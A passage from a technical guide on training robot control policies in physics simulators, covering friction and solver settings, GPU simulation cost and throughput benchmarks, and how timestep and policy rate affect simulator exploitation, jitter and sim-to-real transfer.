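Low ground friction helps a robot that slides, like the humanoid that slid along on its hips. For a 30 kg robot, reducing the coefficient from 0.8 to 0.4 cuts the resistance to sliding from 235 to 118 N. MuJoCo has a separate coefficient for friction against twisting, which applies only if the engineer enables it. Without twisting friction, a robot can pivot freely on a single point of contact, and lowering ordinary friction doesn't prevent this.

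Setting the cap on push-apart speed too low can also preserve an exploit. With a cap of 0.1 m/s, a 5 mm overlap takes 50 ms to clear, or ten timesteps of 5 ms. A simulated hand that has sunk into an object might keep its hold for that long, and a policy could learn to squeeze again before the two separate.

To check for this kind of exploit, the engineer can run the finished policy with the pessimistic parameter returned to its measured value. This should make the task easier, so a large drop in return suggests that the policy relied on the pessimistic value, though it may also have adapted to that value in harmless ways. MuJoCo can override the friction, stiffness and margin of every contact without changing the model. The override doesn't cover joint friction, which the engineer has to change in the model before checking whether the robot's limbs sag.

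## The computing cost of finer simulation on GPUs

Lowering a friction coefficient takes no extra computation. Halving the timestep or doubling the solver iterations adds computation but rarely doubles training time, because the physics engine accounts for only part of that time. The increase depends on the robot, the learning algorithm and how well the work fits on a GPU.

### A cost model

A simple model of the time for one policy step is

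time = decimation × (collision detection + iterations × cost per iteration) + policy inference + learning update

The decimation term covers only physics. Policy inference is the time the network needs to compute its actions. The learning update doesn't happen at every step. Many engineers train robots with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which collects a batch of experience, updates the network and then collects a new batch. If the update comes after every 24 policy steps, each step's share of the update time is one 24th.

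Suppose, as an illustration, that physics takes 60% of the training time. Halving the timestep at a fixed policy rate doubles the decimation, so 60 units of physics become 120. The other 40 units stay the same. Training now takes 160 units, or 1.6 times as long. If physics has a share p of the training time and a refinement multiplies its work by k,

new time / old time = (1 − p) + p × k

| Share of physics | Timestep halved | Timestep quartered |
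|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times as long | 1.6 times as long |
| 60% | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 3.7 |

Extra solver iterations lengthen only part of the physics computation. If physics takes 60 of every 100 units of training time and solver iterations take 30 of those 60, doubling the iterations makes training 1.3 times as long. Halving the timestep as well makes it 2.2 times as long, more than the 1.9 times obtained by adding the two increases, because each extra timestep also includes the extra iterations.

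An engineer can estimate p without a profiler by timing a short training run at two timesteps. If halving the timestep makes the run 1.35 times as long, physics takes about 35% of the original time.

It's best not to do this right at the start of training. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) reports that simulating the four-legged robot ANYmal C in Isaac Gym took about twice as long in the first minutes of training as at the end. Untrained robots fall, which adds contacts and resets. The robots also started close together, so the engine spent time detecting contacts between neighbours that it then ignored.

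### What the model leaves out

Some simulated copies of the robot, called worlds, need more solver iterations than others. In Kamino, the engine for robots with closed linkages, Tsounis and colleagues let each world stop once its forces converge, but the next timestep can't start until every world in the batch has finished. If one world in a thousand needs the full number of iterations, a batch of 4,096 contains at least one such world 98% of the time. Raising the iteration limit for a few difficult contacts can therefore lengthen nearly every timestep.

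The delay is only partial, because worlds that stop early free up the processor for the others. A test of three simulated ants that need different amounts of computation gives a rough idea of the effect. With 2,048 worlds, Kamino computed about 287,000 samples per second for a three-legged ant, 130,000 for a four-legged one and 53,000 for a five-legged one. A mixture of all three ran at 86,000. It would have run at 53,000 if every world had taken as long as a five-legged ant, and at about 100,000 with an even split and no waiting.

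Contacts also take up memory. GPU engines usually reserve a fixed amount of space for them in advance, and the default can be tight. *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) is a library of robot-training tasks that includes walking for the Unitree G1 humanoid. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *LocoMuJoCo*, found that this task came with space for 8 contacts and 90 constraints per robot, which a standing G1 fills exactly. They raised the limits to 16 and 128 for their tests. An engine with a full buffer has no room for another contact. If it drops the contact, a foot could sink through the floor, and a policy could learn to exploit that.

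Memory seldom stops engineers from refining a simulation. A smaller timestep can reuse the same buffers, so it needs no more memory. Tsounis and colleagues found that memory use grew in proportion to the number of worlds but was not the main bottleneck for any robot they tested. In Al-Hafez and colleagues' tests, MuJoCo Warp needed at most about 3 GiB for 8,192 G1 robots. MJX, another GPU version of MuJoCo, needed 16.6 GiB for the same number with self-collisions enabled, on a card with 24 GB.

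Throughput also stops growing once the GPU has no idle capacity left, which happened with Kamino at a few thousand worlds. Adding a few more worlds could then reduce throughput, because the GPU needed another round of work for the worlds that didn't fit. CPUs reach their limit with far fewer environments. In *MuJoCoUni*, Jia and Wu (2026) ran ordinary MuJoCo on 16 processor threads, and throughput levelled off at around 256 to 512 environments.

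Below that limit, idle parts of the GPU can handle some of the extra work within a timestep, such as additional contacts. Timesteps must run in sequence because each one needs the result of the one before it, so a smaller timestep is likely to increase the running time even when half the GPU is idle.

A very small timestep on a GPU may also introduce rounding error. The GPU solvers that Tsounis and colleagues tested use 32-bit numbers, which are about 0.008 mm apart near 100 m from the origin. Large training terrains can easily put robots that far out. If an engine stores positions this way, any movement of less than 0.004 mm per timestep rounds to zero. At a 5 ms timestep, this freezes a body moving slower than 0.8 mm/s, which hardly matters, but at 0.2 ms it freezes anything slower than 19 mm/s. MuJoCo on a CPU uses 64-bit numbers by default and avoids the problem.

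### Measured throughput on the Unitree G1

The most useful measurements come from Al-Hafez and colleagues, who rebuilt two existing G1 walking tasks, one from mjlab and one from MuJoCo Playground, in their own library and ran both on one NVIDIA RTX 4090. Both tasks have a 50 Hz policy and a 5 ms timestep, so the decimation is 4, but their other settings differ considerably. The throughputs below are for LocoMuJoCo running on MuJoCo Warp.

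| | mjlab's task | Playground's task |
|---|---|---|
| Solver iterations | 10 | 3 |
| Line-search iterations | 20 | 5 |
| Collision model | 34 shapes, with self-collision | 5 contact pairs |
| Space for contacts, per robot | 48 | 16 |
| Steps per second, 1,024 robots | 185,070 | 323,233 |
| Steps per second, 4,096 robots | 338,543 | 644,162 |
| Steps per second, 8,192 robots | 377,642 | 727,907 |

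With 4,096 robots or more, Playground's task, which uses 3 solver iterations, runs about 1.9 times as fast as the task that uses 10. The collision shapes, robot models and tasks also differ, so this gap doesn't show how much the extra iterations slow the simulation. Al-Hafez and colleagues warn that throughputs are comparable only within a task.

In another of their tests, limiting mjlab's task to contacts between the feet and the floor changed throughput on MuJoCo Warp by less than 5%, so self-collision probably explains little of the gap. The number of foot contacts, the size of the buffers and the work outside the physics engine could still contribute. Measuring the cost of the iterations would require running one task several times and changing only the iteration limits between runs.

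The same test suggests that turning off self-collision is a poor way to save time on MuJoCo Warp. The speed gain was only a few per cent, and the policy may learn to swing an arm through the robot's own body. However, the benchmark sent zero actions throughout, so the robots may have collided with themselves less often than they would early in training.

With 4,096 robots, MJX ran at 68,343 steps per second without self-collision and 7,870 with it. At every timestep, it checks all 502 pairs of shapes that could touch, while MuJoCo Warp first discards pairs that are far apart. A more complete collision model can therefore slow one version of MuJoCo by 5% and another almost ninefold.

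A better integrator may also slow simulation. The benchmark used the *Euler* integrator and left out mjlab's domain randomisation, which varies the physics between simulated robots. With mjlab's usual *implicitfast* integrator and the randomisation restored, its speed with 4,096 robots fell from about 315,000 to 244,000 steps per second, a drop of 22%. The measurement doesn't separate the two changes, so the integrator may account for only a small part of the drop.

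Steps per second can also be misleading when policy rates differ. LocoMuJoCo's own older G1 task, with 2 solver iterations and 4 line-search iterations, reached 786,875 steps per second with 4,096 robots, compared with 644,162 for Playground's task. However, the older task runs at 100 Hz, so each step covers 10 ms instead of 20 ms. It therefore simulates about 7,900 seconds of robot motion per second of real time, compared with about 12,900 for Playground's task.

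These figures exclude policy inference and learning, so a full training run will be slower. They help estimate the computing time for physics, along with some time for observations and rewards.

### A slower solver with a longer timestep

Simulated time matters even more when comparing solvers, because a solver that is slow per timestep may need fewer timesteps. Tsounis and colleagues measured the following throughputs for BDX, their two-legged robot without closed linkages. A sample is one physics timestep in one world.

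| Solver | Samples per second |
|---|---|
| Kamino | 240,000 |
| XPBD | 580,000 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 6,100,000 |

At the same timestep, Kamino is about 25 times slower than MuJoCo Warp. BDX is a bad case for Kamino because a simpler method handles its joints well. The Iron Man figure, which has 13 closed loops, suits Kamino much better. Kamino simulated it stably at a 5 ms timestep, while MuJoCo Warp and XPBD needed 0.2 ms. One simulated second then takes 200 timesteps instead of 5,000, and this 25-fold reduction would cancel a 25-fold difference in speed.

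That is only a break-even calculation. The speed ratio for the Iron Man figure could be quite different from BDX's, since the time needed to compute a timestep depends on the number of joints, loops and contacts. Still, an engineer whose robot needs very small timesteps should compare solvers by simulated seconds per real second, running each at the longest timestep that passes the replay test.

Kamino's own solver settings also affect its speed. Each of its iterations has to solve a set of linear equations that connects all the contacts and joints. Kamino can do this in two ways:

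- The dense method builds the full matrix and factorises it, which means splitting it into simpler matrices that make the equations quick to solve. It does this once per timestep and reuses the result in every iteration.
- The sparse method never builds the matrix. It improves an approximate solution in a small number of passes, 15 in the throughput tests, within each iteration.

The dense method was faster for small robots and the sparse one for large models such as the Iron Man figure. Leaving the zeros out when storing the matrix that links forces to joints and contacts always helped the dense method. Tsounis and colleagues switched off early stopping for these tests and ran 100 iterations in every timestep, so ordinary training may be faster.

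The dense method needs an extra term in the cost model:

cost of a timestep = collision detection + setup + iterations × cost per iteration

Halving the timestep doubles the setup time, which includes factorisation, while doubling the iterations doesn't change it. If factorisation takes most of the solver's time, adding iterations is the refinement that needs less computation, provided that it fixes the error the policy is exploiting.

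Training in Kamino is slow by current standards but practical. Training a walking policy for DR Legs, a two-legged robot with six closed loops, took about 3.5 hours on an RTX 5090. The team simulated 4,096 copies of the robot with a 4 ms timestep and a decimation of 5.

### Simulation speed and learning speed

Throughput is only half of what determines the training time:

training time = steps needed to learn the task / steps per second

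Refining a simulation reduces the number of steps it runs per second, but it can also change the number of steps needed for training. If a coarse simulation contains an easy exploit, the reward may rise quickly at first, and removing the exploit will make learning look slower. A fair comparison requires testing the policies from both simulations in the reference simulation.

In 2021, Rudin and colleagues used parallel simulation on a single RTX A6000 GPU to train one ANYmal policy for flat ground in under four minutes and another for rough terrain and stairs in under 20. They list training times of 12 to 120 hours for earlier four-legged robots. The real ANYmal climbed and descended stairs with the rough-terrain policy, though they limited its speed to 0.6 m/s because its terrain map was less reliable at high speed.

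"Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning" got part of its speed from making the simulation as coarse as possible. Its supplement recommends maximising the timestep to maximise throughput. The researchers used 5 ms, with four timesteps for each policy step. (The supplement says that they could not go "smaller" than 5 ms, but the argument makes sense only if they meant larger.) The neural network that modelled the ANYmal robot's motors set this limit, not the physics engine, because the network became unstable at larger timesteps. The researchers also reduced the robot's collision model to its feet, shanks, knees and base, and replaced a fine grid of terrain heights with a simpler mesh.

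Since then, training time for simple walking has stayed at a few minutes, and engineers have applied the same approach to harder robots. Zakka and colleagues trained the four-legged Unitree Go1 on flat ground within five minutes on two RTX 4090 cards. Training took under 15 minutes for the Berkeley Humanoid and under 30 for the G1. All three policies worked on the real robots after further training on rough terrain.

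An engineer might hope to pay for a smaller timestep by simulating more robots at once. Rudin and colleagues' experiments show why this doesn't work very well. The size of each training batch is

batch size = number of robots × policy steps per robot

If the batch size stays the same, simulating more robots means collecting fewer consecutive steps from each. PPO learned poorly when each robot contributed fewer than about 25 policy steps, or half a second, because the algorithm uses several consecutive rewards to estimate how good an action was. Larger batches avoid this problem but take longer to collect and process. For the task studied, 2,048 to 4,096 robots gave the best balance, and throughput grew more slowly beyond about 4,000.

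Halving the timestep without doubling the decimation could cause the same problem, because 25 policy steps would then cover only a quarter of a second.

Adding GPUs speeds up training, but less than proportionally. Zakka and colleagues trained a robot hand to turn a cube in about 2,080 seconds on one RTX 4090 and about 670 seconds on eight H100 data-centre GPUs, which is about three times as fast. They used 8,192 environments in both cases and say that a larger number should suit the bigger system better.

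The learning algorithm can affect training time more than finer simulation does. LocoMuJoCo includes the SuperMimic algorithm, which trains a learned simulator on data from the physics engine, then improves the policy by calculating how changes to the policy would affect the predicted motion. Al-Hafez and colleagues used it to train a G1 policy on 153 million environment steps in about 50 minutes, or about 51,000 steps per second. Simulating that many steps would take seven and a half minutes at the 338,543 steps per second they measured for mjlab's walking task.

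This suggests that physics took about 15% of the run, so halving the timestep would have added only about 15% to the training time. The estimate is rough because the training run used a different GPU, a different task and domain randomisation. But it shows that a finer simulation can add little to training time when the learning algorithm takes a lot of compute.

### Coarse training with a fine finish

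Engineers rarely train a policy only once. Zakka and colleagues point out that someone has to design the reward, watch how the policy behaves, adjust the reward and train again. If finer simulation doubles the time each run takes, the engineer can try only half as many rewards in a day, so it makes sense to start with coarse settings and add accuracy later.

Within one run, this would mean training mostly at a normal timestep and finishing at a smaller one. In the example where physics takes 60% of the time, cutting the timestep to a quarter for the whole run makes it 2.8 times as long. Cutting it only for the last 10% of the environment steps makes the run 1.18 times as long. The savings could be larger in practice, because physics is slowest early in training, when the robots keep falling.

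The policy may build its gait around an exploit during the coarse stage, and a short fine stage may not undo it. Hu and colleagues had a similar problem with their six-legged robot, which jittered badly when they added joint friction after the policy could already walk. Part of the trouble may be that PPO also trains a second network to predict future rewards, and after the switch its predictions still reflect the coarse simulator. Replaying the policy at the smaller timestep before the fine stage would show how much it has to unlearn. If its return barely changes, the fine stage is unnecessary.

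There is little direct evidence for or against starting training in a coarse simulation and finishing in a fine one. Zakka and colleagues trained their walking robots on flat ground and then on rough terrain, but that made the task harder without making the physics more accurate. A proper test would train one group of policies at the coarse setting and then the fine one, train another group at the fine setting throughout for the same total computing time, and compare the two groups in the reference simulation.

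Yao, Cao and colleagues divided the work in a related way in *Adaptive actuation of magnetic soft robots using deep reinforcement learning* (2022). Their robots are 20 mm strips of soft magnetic material that crawl or roll when the surrounding magnetic field changes. They trained policies in simulation, then changed some of the simulator's settings and ran the trained policies again to produce a sequence of magnetic fields, which they applied to the real robots without feedback.

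The second stage is a good place to spend computing time because the fields change 100 times a second, so a ten-second sequence needs only 1,000 policy steps. But the policies didn't learn during this stage, so it is more like running a finished policy in a reference simulation than finishing the policy's training there.

Yao and colleagues also used a less accurate model because the alternative was too slow for reinforcement learning. They modelled each robot as a flexible rod rather than using a finite-element model, which divides the material into many small pieces. When they compared both models with an earlier study's experiments on a 3.7 mm robot, the finite-element model matched better, but the rod model still captured how the robot bent. Their own robots followed the simulated gaits closely but reached full height about 0.3 seconds sooner than in simulation, because the rod model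 had too much damping, which a smaller timestep would not have corrected.

### Fine settings for testing only

The option that requires the least computation is to train with coarse settings and use fine ones only in the reference simulation. A test there of 100 episodes, each lasting 20 seconds at 50 Hz, would take 100,000 policy steps. Rudin and colleagues' training run for rough terrain took about 147 million. Even if the fine settings made each test step require ten times as much computation, the test would use less than 1% as much as the training.

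Running the 100 episodes doesn't require a GPU. In Al-Hafez and colleagues' benchmark, ordinary MuJoCo ran the G1 task at 8,296 steps per second on eight CPU processes. At that speed, the episodes would take about 12 seconds with a 5 ms timestep and should take under two minutes with a timestep one-eighth as long. For a single robot, MuJoCo ran 1,126 steps per second on the CPU, compared with 402 for the fastest GPU engine.

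LocoMuJoCo's procedure for real robots includes tests of this kind. Engineers run the exported policy in ordinary MuJoCo, then connect it to a simulated robot through the real robot's communication software, so it has to act on slightly delayed sensor readings. Unlike a smaller timestep, the second test can reveal that a policy depends on instant feedback.

Testing only detects exploitation, and the engineer still has to correct it. If the engineer trained several policies from different random seeds, it may be enough to pick the one that does best in the fine simulation. If all of them rely on the same exploit, the engineer has to retrain, and it helps to know which setting exposed the problem. For example, if the policies fail only when the timestep shrinks, retraining doesn't also need ten times as many solver iterations.

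### When a less detailed simulator transfers better

In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) argue that a less detailed simulator can produce policies that work better on real robots. They trained four-legged robots to find their way through unfamiliar buildings using a depth camera. Once a second, a policy used the camera image to set how fast the body should move forward, move sideways and turn.

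They compared two ways of carrying out those commands in simulation. In the dynamic version, a walking controller turned the commands into joint torques, and the physics engine computed the motion and contacts 240 times a second. In the kinematic version, the simulator multiplied the commanded speed by the elapsed time and placed the robot directly at its new position, without simulating walking. If the new position would cause a collision, the robot stayed where it was.

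On a real Spot robot, the kinematic policy reached its goal in all five test episodes, while the dynamic policies succeeded in 20 to 60% of them. Five episodes is a small test, but the simulated results were similar across three robots and 1,100 episodes. For example, when Truong and colleagues tested policies for the Unitree A1 with full physics, those trained in the kinematic version of the iGibson simulator succeeded 62.1% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those trained with iGibson's full physics.

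Speed explains part of this. The kinematic policies learned from ten times as much experience in less than half the time, or about 23 times as many steps per second. Truong and colleagues also believe that the dynamic policies adapted too closely to the errors of the simulator they were trained in. The dynamic policies trained in Habitat had a success rate of 49.8% there but only 22.3% in iGibson, although both simulators use the same physics engine.

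The walking controllers complicate the comparison. Training used one controller, most of the simulated tests used another, and the real Spot used a third, made by Boston Dynamics. The kinematic policies trained without a controller, but a dynamic policy could have adapted to quirks of its training controller, such as turning less than commanded, without exploiting any error in the physics.

This is good evidence for simplifying the simulator when another system already handles the walking, but it doesn't show that a policy controlling the joints directly would benefit from a longer timestep or fewer solver iterations. Truong and colleagues removed the legs' motion and the contact forces, so there were no foot contacts to exploit. A coarse simulation of walking still computes those contacts, but less accurately, and a policy that controls the joints can exploit the errors.

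## Slower policies: control rate and decimation

Raising the decimation makes a policy hold each action for longer, so it can't change its commands quickly. It needs no extra computation and has better experimental support than smaller timesteps or extra solver iterations. In a test on a real robot arm, the share of runs that ended in shaking fell from 21.8% to 5.0% when the policy rate dropped from 100 to 10 Hz. The drawbacks are that the policy reacts more slowly and, on some robots, never learns to walk.

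### What holding an action prevents

A policy shakes a joint fastest by alternating between two targets. Each cycle takes two actions, so the highest frequency the policy can command is half the policy rate.

Suppose a contact flaw moves a robot forward 0.1 mm each time a foot reverses direction. With a 5 ms timestep, the policy could gain the following speeds from this flaw.

| Decimation | Policy rate | Fastest shaking | Speed gained from the flaw |
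|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 Hz | 100 Hz | 20 mm/s |
| 4 | 50 Hz | 25 Hz | 5 mm/s |
| 20 | 10 Hz | 5 Hz | 1 mm/s |

At 200 Hz, shaking moves the robot about as fast as slow walking. At 10 Hz, shaking earns almost no reward, so even a clumsy step scores higher and training moves towards stepping. Lowering the control rate may help less than the table suggests, because a joint that reverses less often has time to swing further, and each reversal may then move the robot further.

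An action filter also removes fast commands, but it lets the policy keep reading its sensors and responding at the full rate.

### Joints that settle between commands

A slow policy also depends less on the details of the motors. The light joint in the timestep example has an inertia of 0.005 kg m², a stiffness gain of 80 and a damping gain of 2, but the real motor might behave as if its stiffness gain were only 60. The table shows what fraction of the distance to a new target the simulated and real joints would each cover from rest before the next action.

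| Policy rate | Simulated joint | Real joint | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Hz | 11% | 8% | 25% |
| 50 Hz | 54% | 43% | 20% |
| 25 Hz | 81% | 70% | 13% |
| 10 Hz | 99% | 96% | 3% |
| 5 Hz | 100% | 99.8% | under 0.2% |

At 200 Hz, the real joint moves a quarter less per control step than the simulated joint. At 5 Hz, both joints nearly reach their target within a step, so the policy receives nearly the same joint positions on the robot as in training.

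Gangapurwala and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated joint that follows a sine wave at four stiffness gains between 50 and 95. When the target changes 5 times a second, the joint reaches nearly the same position at all four gains before the next target arrives. They conclude that a slow policy works like a planner, choosing poses and leaving the PD controller to reach them, while a fast policy has to learn how the motors respond.

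This works only if the joint settles before the next action arrives. With the same gains, a joint with an inertia of 0.1 kg m² overshoots, and its oscillation takes about 0.1 seconds to shrink to 37% of its initial size. At 25 Hz, actions arrive every 0.04 seconds, so the joint would still be swinging. A longer wait also doesn't remove the error caused by a load. A joint carrying 4 N·m settles 2.9° from its target with a stiffness gain of 80 and 3.8° away with a gain of 60.

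Longer holds also make the commands more abrupt. If a joint has to move at 2 rad/s, its target jumps by about 0.04 rad per action at 50 Hz and 0.2 rad at 10 Hz. With a stiffness gain of 80, each jump adds 3.2 N·m of torque at 50 Hz and 16 N·m at 10 Hz.

### How the rate changes the learning problem

The discount factor γ applies once per action, so the value of a future reward halves after

n = ln 0.5 / ln γ

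actions. For γ = 0.98, n is about 34. As Gangapurwala and colleagues point out, 34 actions last 0.17 seconds at 200 Hz and 6.8 seconds at 5 Hz.

If a walking robot's leg takes 0.6 seconds to swing forward, the swing lasts 120 actions at 200 Hz, and a reward for landing well is discounted to 9% of its value when the foot lifts off. At 5 Hz the swing lasts three actions and the reward keeps 94% of its value. An engineer who lowers the policy rate without changing γ therefore also lengthens the policy's horizon in seconds, and may credit the slower rate for an improvement that came from the longer horizon.

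To keep the half-life at T seconds for a policy rate of f, the discount has to be

γ = exp(ln 0.5 / (f × T))

Gangapurwala and colleagues used T = 3 seconds, which gives these values.

| Policy rate | Discount per action |
|---|---|
| 200 Hz | 0.9988 |
| 50 Hz | 0.9954 |
| 25 Hz | 0.9908 |
| 10 Hz | 0.9772 |
| 5 Hz | 0.9548 |

PPO, the training algorithm in most of these experiments, has a second factor, λ, which sets how strongly later rewards affect its estimate of how good an action was. λ also applies once per action, so it probably needs a similar adjustment.

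The reward also needs adjusting when the policy rate changes. Gangapurwala and colleagues summed it at every 2.5 ms physics timestep instead of at every action, so the same motion earned the same reward at any policy rate. They still had to adjust two terms slightly, one of which penalised large changes between consecutive actions. Halving the policy rate doubles the size of these changes for the same motion. A squared penalty is then four times as large per action, or twice as large per second if the code applies it once per action. Unless it is retuned, this penalty would push a slow policy towards moving less.

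### Jitter on a Franka arm

Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, measured the effect of the policy rate on a real Franka Research 3, an arm with seven joints. The policies had to move the joints or the hand to a target and stay there. The experiment covered 49 combinations of stiffness and damping gains, and had four stages:

1. For each combination, the team moved the real joints in a smooth wave for four seconds. A search algorithm then adjusted the simulated motors' gains, friction and rotor inertia until the simulated motion matched.
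2. They trained policies with PPO in the matched simulator, using a 10 ms physics timestep and a policy rate of 50 Hz. A second search tuned how far each action could move the target, and favoured settings that kept the arm within its position, speed and torque limits.
3. They ran the policies on the real arm without further training, 30 times for each combination of gains.
4. They trained new policies at 10, 20 and 100 Hz and ran those on the arm as well. The physics timestep, the fitted motor parameters and the real arm's 1,000 Hz controller stayed the same.

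By the end of a run, the arm should be still. To detect jitter, the team calculated the standard deviation of each joint's speed over the last two seconds of each run. If the largest of these exceeded 0.04 rad/s, the run counted as a jitter failure. The median was 0.001 rad/s for arms that settled and 0.675 rad/s for arms that jittered, so the exact threshold hardly matters.

Jitter failures fell from 21.8% of runs at 100 Hz to 5.0% at 10 Hz, with the sharpest drop between 50 and 20 Hz. Bronars and colleagues explain that a slower policy gives the joints time to come to rest between actions, so it has fewer chances to respond to a brief, unfamiliar reading and turn it into an oscillation.

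This is strong evidence that slower policies jitter less on this arm, but weaker evidence about exploitation. The team counted shaking rather than lost return, so the experiment doesn't give an exploitation gap. The jittering policies probably learned quick corrections that worked in the simulator but set off oscillations on the real arm, rather than earning simulated reward by shaking. This counts as simulator exploitation if the corrections worked only because the simulator was wrong, but it is a milder case than the Open Ant's sliding feet.

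The discount may also have contributed. The paper lists a discount of 0.99 and says that only the hold time changed between policy rates. If the discount was therefore 0.99 per step at every rate, its half-life was 0.7 seconds at 100 Hz and 6.9 seconds at 10 Hz, and training gave more weight to staying still at the target for the slower policies. Repeating the experiment with the half-life fixed in seconds would separate the two effects.

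The failures may also come from only a few combinations of gains. If every policy rate had 30 runs per combination, 5.0% is about 74 runs, which could all come from three of the 49 combinations.

### Why the best-fitting gains transferred worst

In the same experiment, high stiffness and heavy damping gave the closest match between the simulated and real waves, with less than a tenth of the error of other gains. Surprisingly, the policies trained with those gains transferred worst. The table shows the mean squared difference between simulated and real motion, with joint positions and speeds combined.

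| Task | Stiff, heavily damped gains | All other gains |
|---|---|---|
| Joint targets | 0.043 | 0.010 |
| Joint targets, simulator varied by up to 10% | 0.060 | 0.018 |
| Hand targets | 0.198 | 0.123 |

The main failure was rapid oscillation, and varying the simulator's parameters during training didn't prevent it. The PD controller was stable when it followed smooth commands, so the oscillation came from the policy and the controller reacting to each other.

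Bronars and colleagues suggest that heavy damping hides effects the simulator lacks, such as flexing in the joints, and that high stiffness hides small errors from gravity and friction, so the fit looks excellent. When a policy controls the arm, however, a stiff controller applies a large torque in response to every small deviation, which pushes the arm into states the policy never encountered in simulation.

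The wave itself may be part of the problem. If time in its formula is measured in the 50 Hz samples the team recorded, the joints completed one cycle every two seconds. A 50 Hz policy can reverse its command 50 times as often as that wave reverses, so the test provided little evidence about the commands that caused trouble. An engineer who fits a simulator to slow, smooth motion should expect it to be accurate only for policies that move that way.

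Bronars and colleagues found policies that succeeded in at least 99% of simulated trials at all four extremes of the gain grid, so success in simulation didn't show which gains would transfer poorly. Because reinforcement learning can usually adapt to the gains it is given, an engineer can choose ones that transfer well. Softer gains and a slower policy both reduce the jitter, but the experiment doesn't show how soft the gains would need to be if the policy were already slow, or how slow the policy would need to be if the gains were already soft.

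### The ANYmal C experiments

The idea that walking robots don't need fast policies dates largely from work by Gangapurwala and colleagues in 2022. Robot controllers at the time often ran at 400 to 1,000 Hz, while animals manage with long delays between sensing and moving, about 58 ms for a 20 kg dog. The team trained policies for ANYmal C at seven rates from 5 to 200 Hz. On the real robot, the 200 Hz policy made the joints vibrate. The vibration weakened at lower rates and was gone at 25 Hz.

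These policies transferred without domain randomisation, although training used a neural network that imitated the robot's motors. The team later left out this network too, and the robot still walked, though less smoothly. At 8 Hz, the robot covered two metres in 1.33 seconds and climbed over wooden railway sleepers.

Slower policies also coped with longer motor delays in simulation.

| Policy rate | Longest delay before failure |
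|---|---|
| 5 Hz | 90 ms |
| 10 Hz | 90 ms |
| 25 Hz | 65 ms |
| 50 Hz | 50 ms |
| 100 Hz | 30 ms |
| 200 Hz | 20 ms |

Simulators often omit or underestimate delay. A policy running at 25 Hz could tolerate a delay error more than three times as large as a policy running at 200 Hz could.

A fast policy can make up much of this difference with better training. The team tested 10 Hz and 200 Hz policies that received terrain data, running each 100 times in simulation. On stairs, the 10 Hz policy succeeded in 86% of runs and the 200 Hz policy in 52%. With domain randomisation and a short history of joint readings, these rates rose to 94% and 95%. The history probably helps a fast policy because one reading can't show how the motors are responding to the last few commands. A slower policy rate may therefore substitute for randomisation and history, and help less when an engineer already uses both.

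Policies at 8, 10 and 25 Hz also learned faster, levelling off within 10,000 training updates, while policies at higher rates needed more. At 25 Hz, an update took 0.4 seconds, so 10,000 took about 67 minutes. At 200 Hz, an update took 1.5 seconds. But every update used 48,000 actions, which cover 240 seconds of simulated walking at 200 Hz and 1,920 seconds at 25 Hz. The 25 Hz policy therefore learned from eight times as much motion per update as the 200 Hz policy, and this difference may explain part of the slower policies' advantage.

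Exploration may also explain some of it. Early in training, PPO adds random noise to each action. In a tenth of a second, a 200 Hz policy outputs 20 random targets that largely cancel out, so the leg trembles in place, while a 10 Hz policy outputs one target and the leg moves to it. The slower policy is therefore more likely to take a step by accident and be rewarded for it.

The 5 Hz policy was too slow. It was harder to train, walked stably on the real robot only at low speed, and couldn't recover once it lost its balance. It takes only three actions per leg swing, so it reacts too late. A body in free fall drops 20 cm in the 200 ms between actions at 5 Hz, compared with 2 mm in the 20 ms between actions at 50 Hz. Of the rates tested, 25 Hz gave the best combination of robustness and quick reactions.

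### When the wrong rate prevents learning

The best policy rate depends on the robot. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained five simulated bodies and repeated each action for a set number of environment steps, averaging ten training runs per setting. The two-legged Walker and the one-legged Hopper learned best with no repeats. The four-legged Ant did best when it used each action twice, and the Humanoid three or four times. The HalfCheetah learned about equally well at every setting.

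These results don't transfer directly to most current robots, which take target positions as actions, because the standard versions of these bodies take torques. A PD controller keeps correcting the joint while the policy holds a target position, but nothing corrects a held torque. A 1 N·m torque error on a joint with an inertia of 0.1 kg m² makes the joint drift 0.1° in 20 ms and 2.9° in 100 ms. The experiments also changed more than the hold time. The algorithm updated the network once per action, so slower policies got fewer updates from the same amount of simulated motion. The paper also lists a single discount factor, 0.99, for all settings.

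Patrizi, Rizzardo and colleagues (2026), in *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion*, found a more drastic failure. They combined a policy with model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the robot to plan a short way ahead, carries out the start of the plan and then plans again. The policy decides when each foot should lift and how fast the body should move, and the MPC works out the motion. On Centauro, a 120 kg robot with four wheeled legs, the policy acted 4 times a second and the MPC planned 20 times a second, so each action lasted for five plans.

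When Patrizi and colleagues varied the number of plans per action, the effect depended on how the robot moved. Robots that could roll on their wheels learned about equally well at most settings. Stepping robots often stayed in place and never learned to lift their feet. A likely reason is that a rolling robot gets some reward for almost any sensible speed command, whereas a stepping robot gets none until it lifts the right feet at the right times. Robots commonly end up standing still when a setting makes the first successful steps too unlikely.

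At a suitable rate, the combination transferred to the real Centauro without domain randomisation. This fits the planner explanation, since the policy never commands the joints directly. But the MPC also limits what the policy can do, so we can't attribute the transfer to the slow rate alone.

Other teams choose slow rates for similar reasons. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) describes a simulation that runs at 500 Hz for numerical stability and a policy that runs at 100 Hz because learning was more efficient and robust at that rate. *Rapidly Learning Soft Robot Control via Implicit Time-Stepping* (2025) cuts the control rate from 3,500 Hz in earlier work on soft robots to 10 Hz, or 2 Hz for tasks with contact. It argues that very fast control lets simulation errors compound and that slower control helps exploration.

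Slowing the policy down doesn't always help. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) reports tests on a real cart that balances a pole. Standard deep reinforcement learning was severely unstable at 100 Hz and produced no verified policy to test at 50 Hz. Policies trained with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the network and favour those that score well, balanced the pole at both rates, so the training algorithm mattered more than the rate in this case.

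### The case for fast policies

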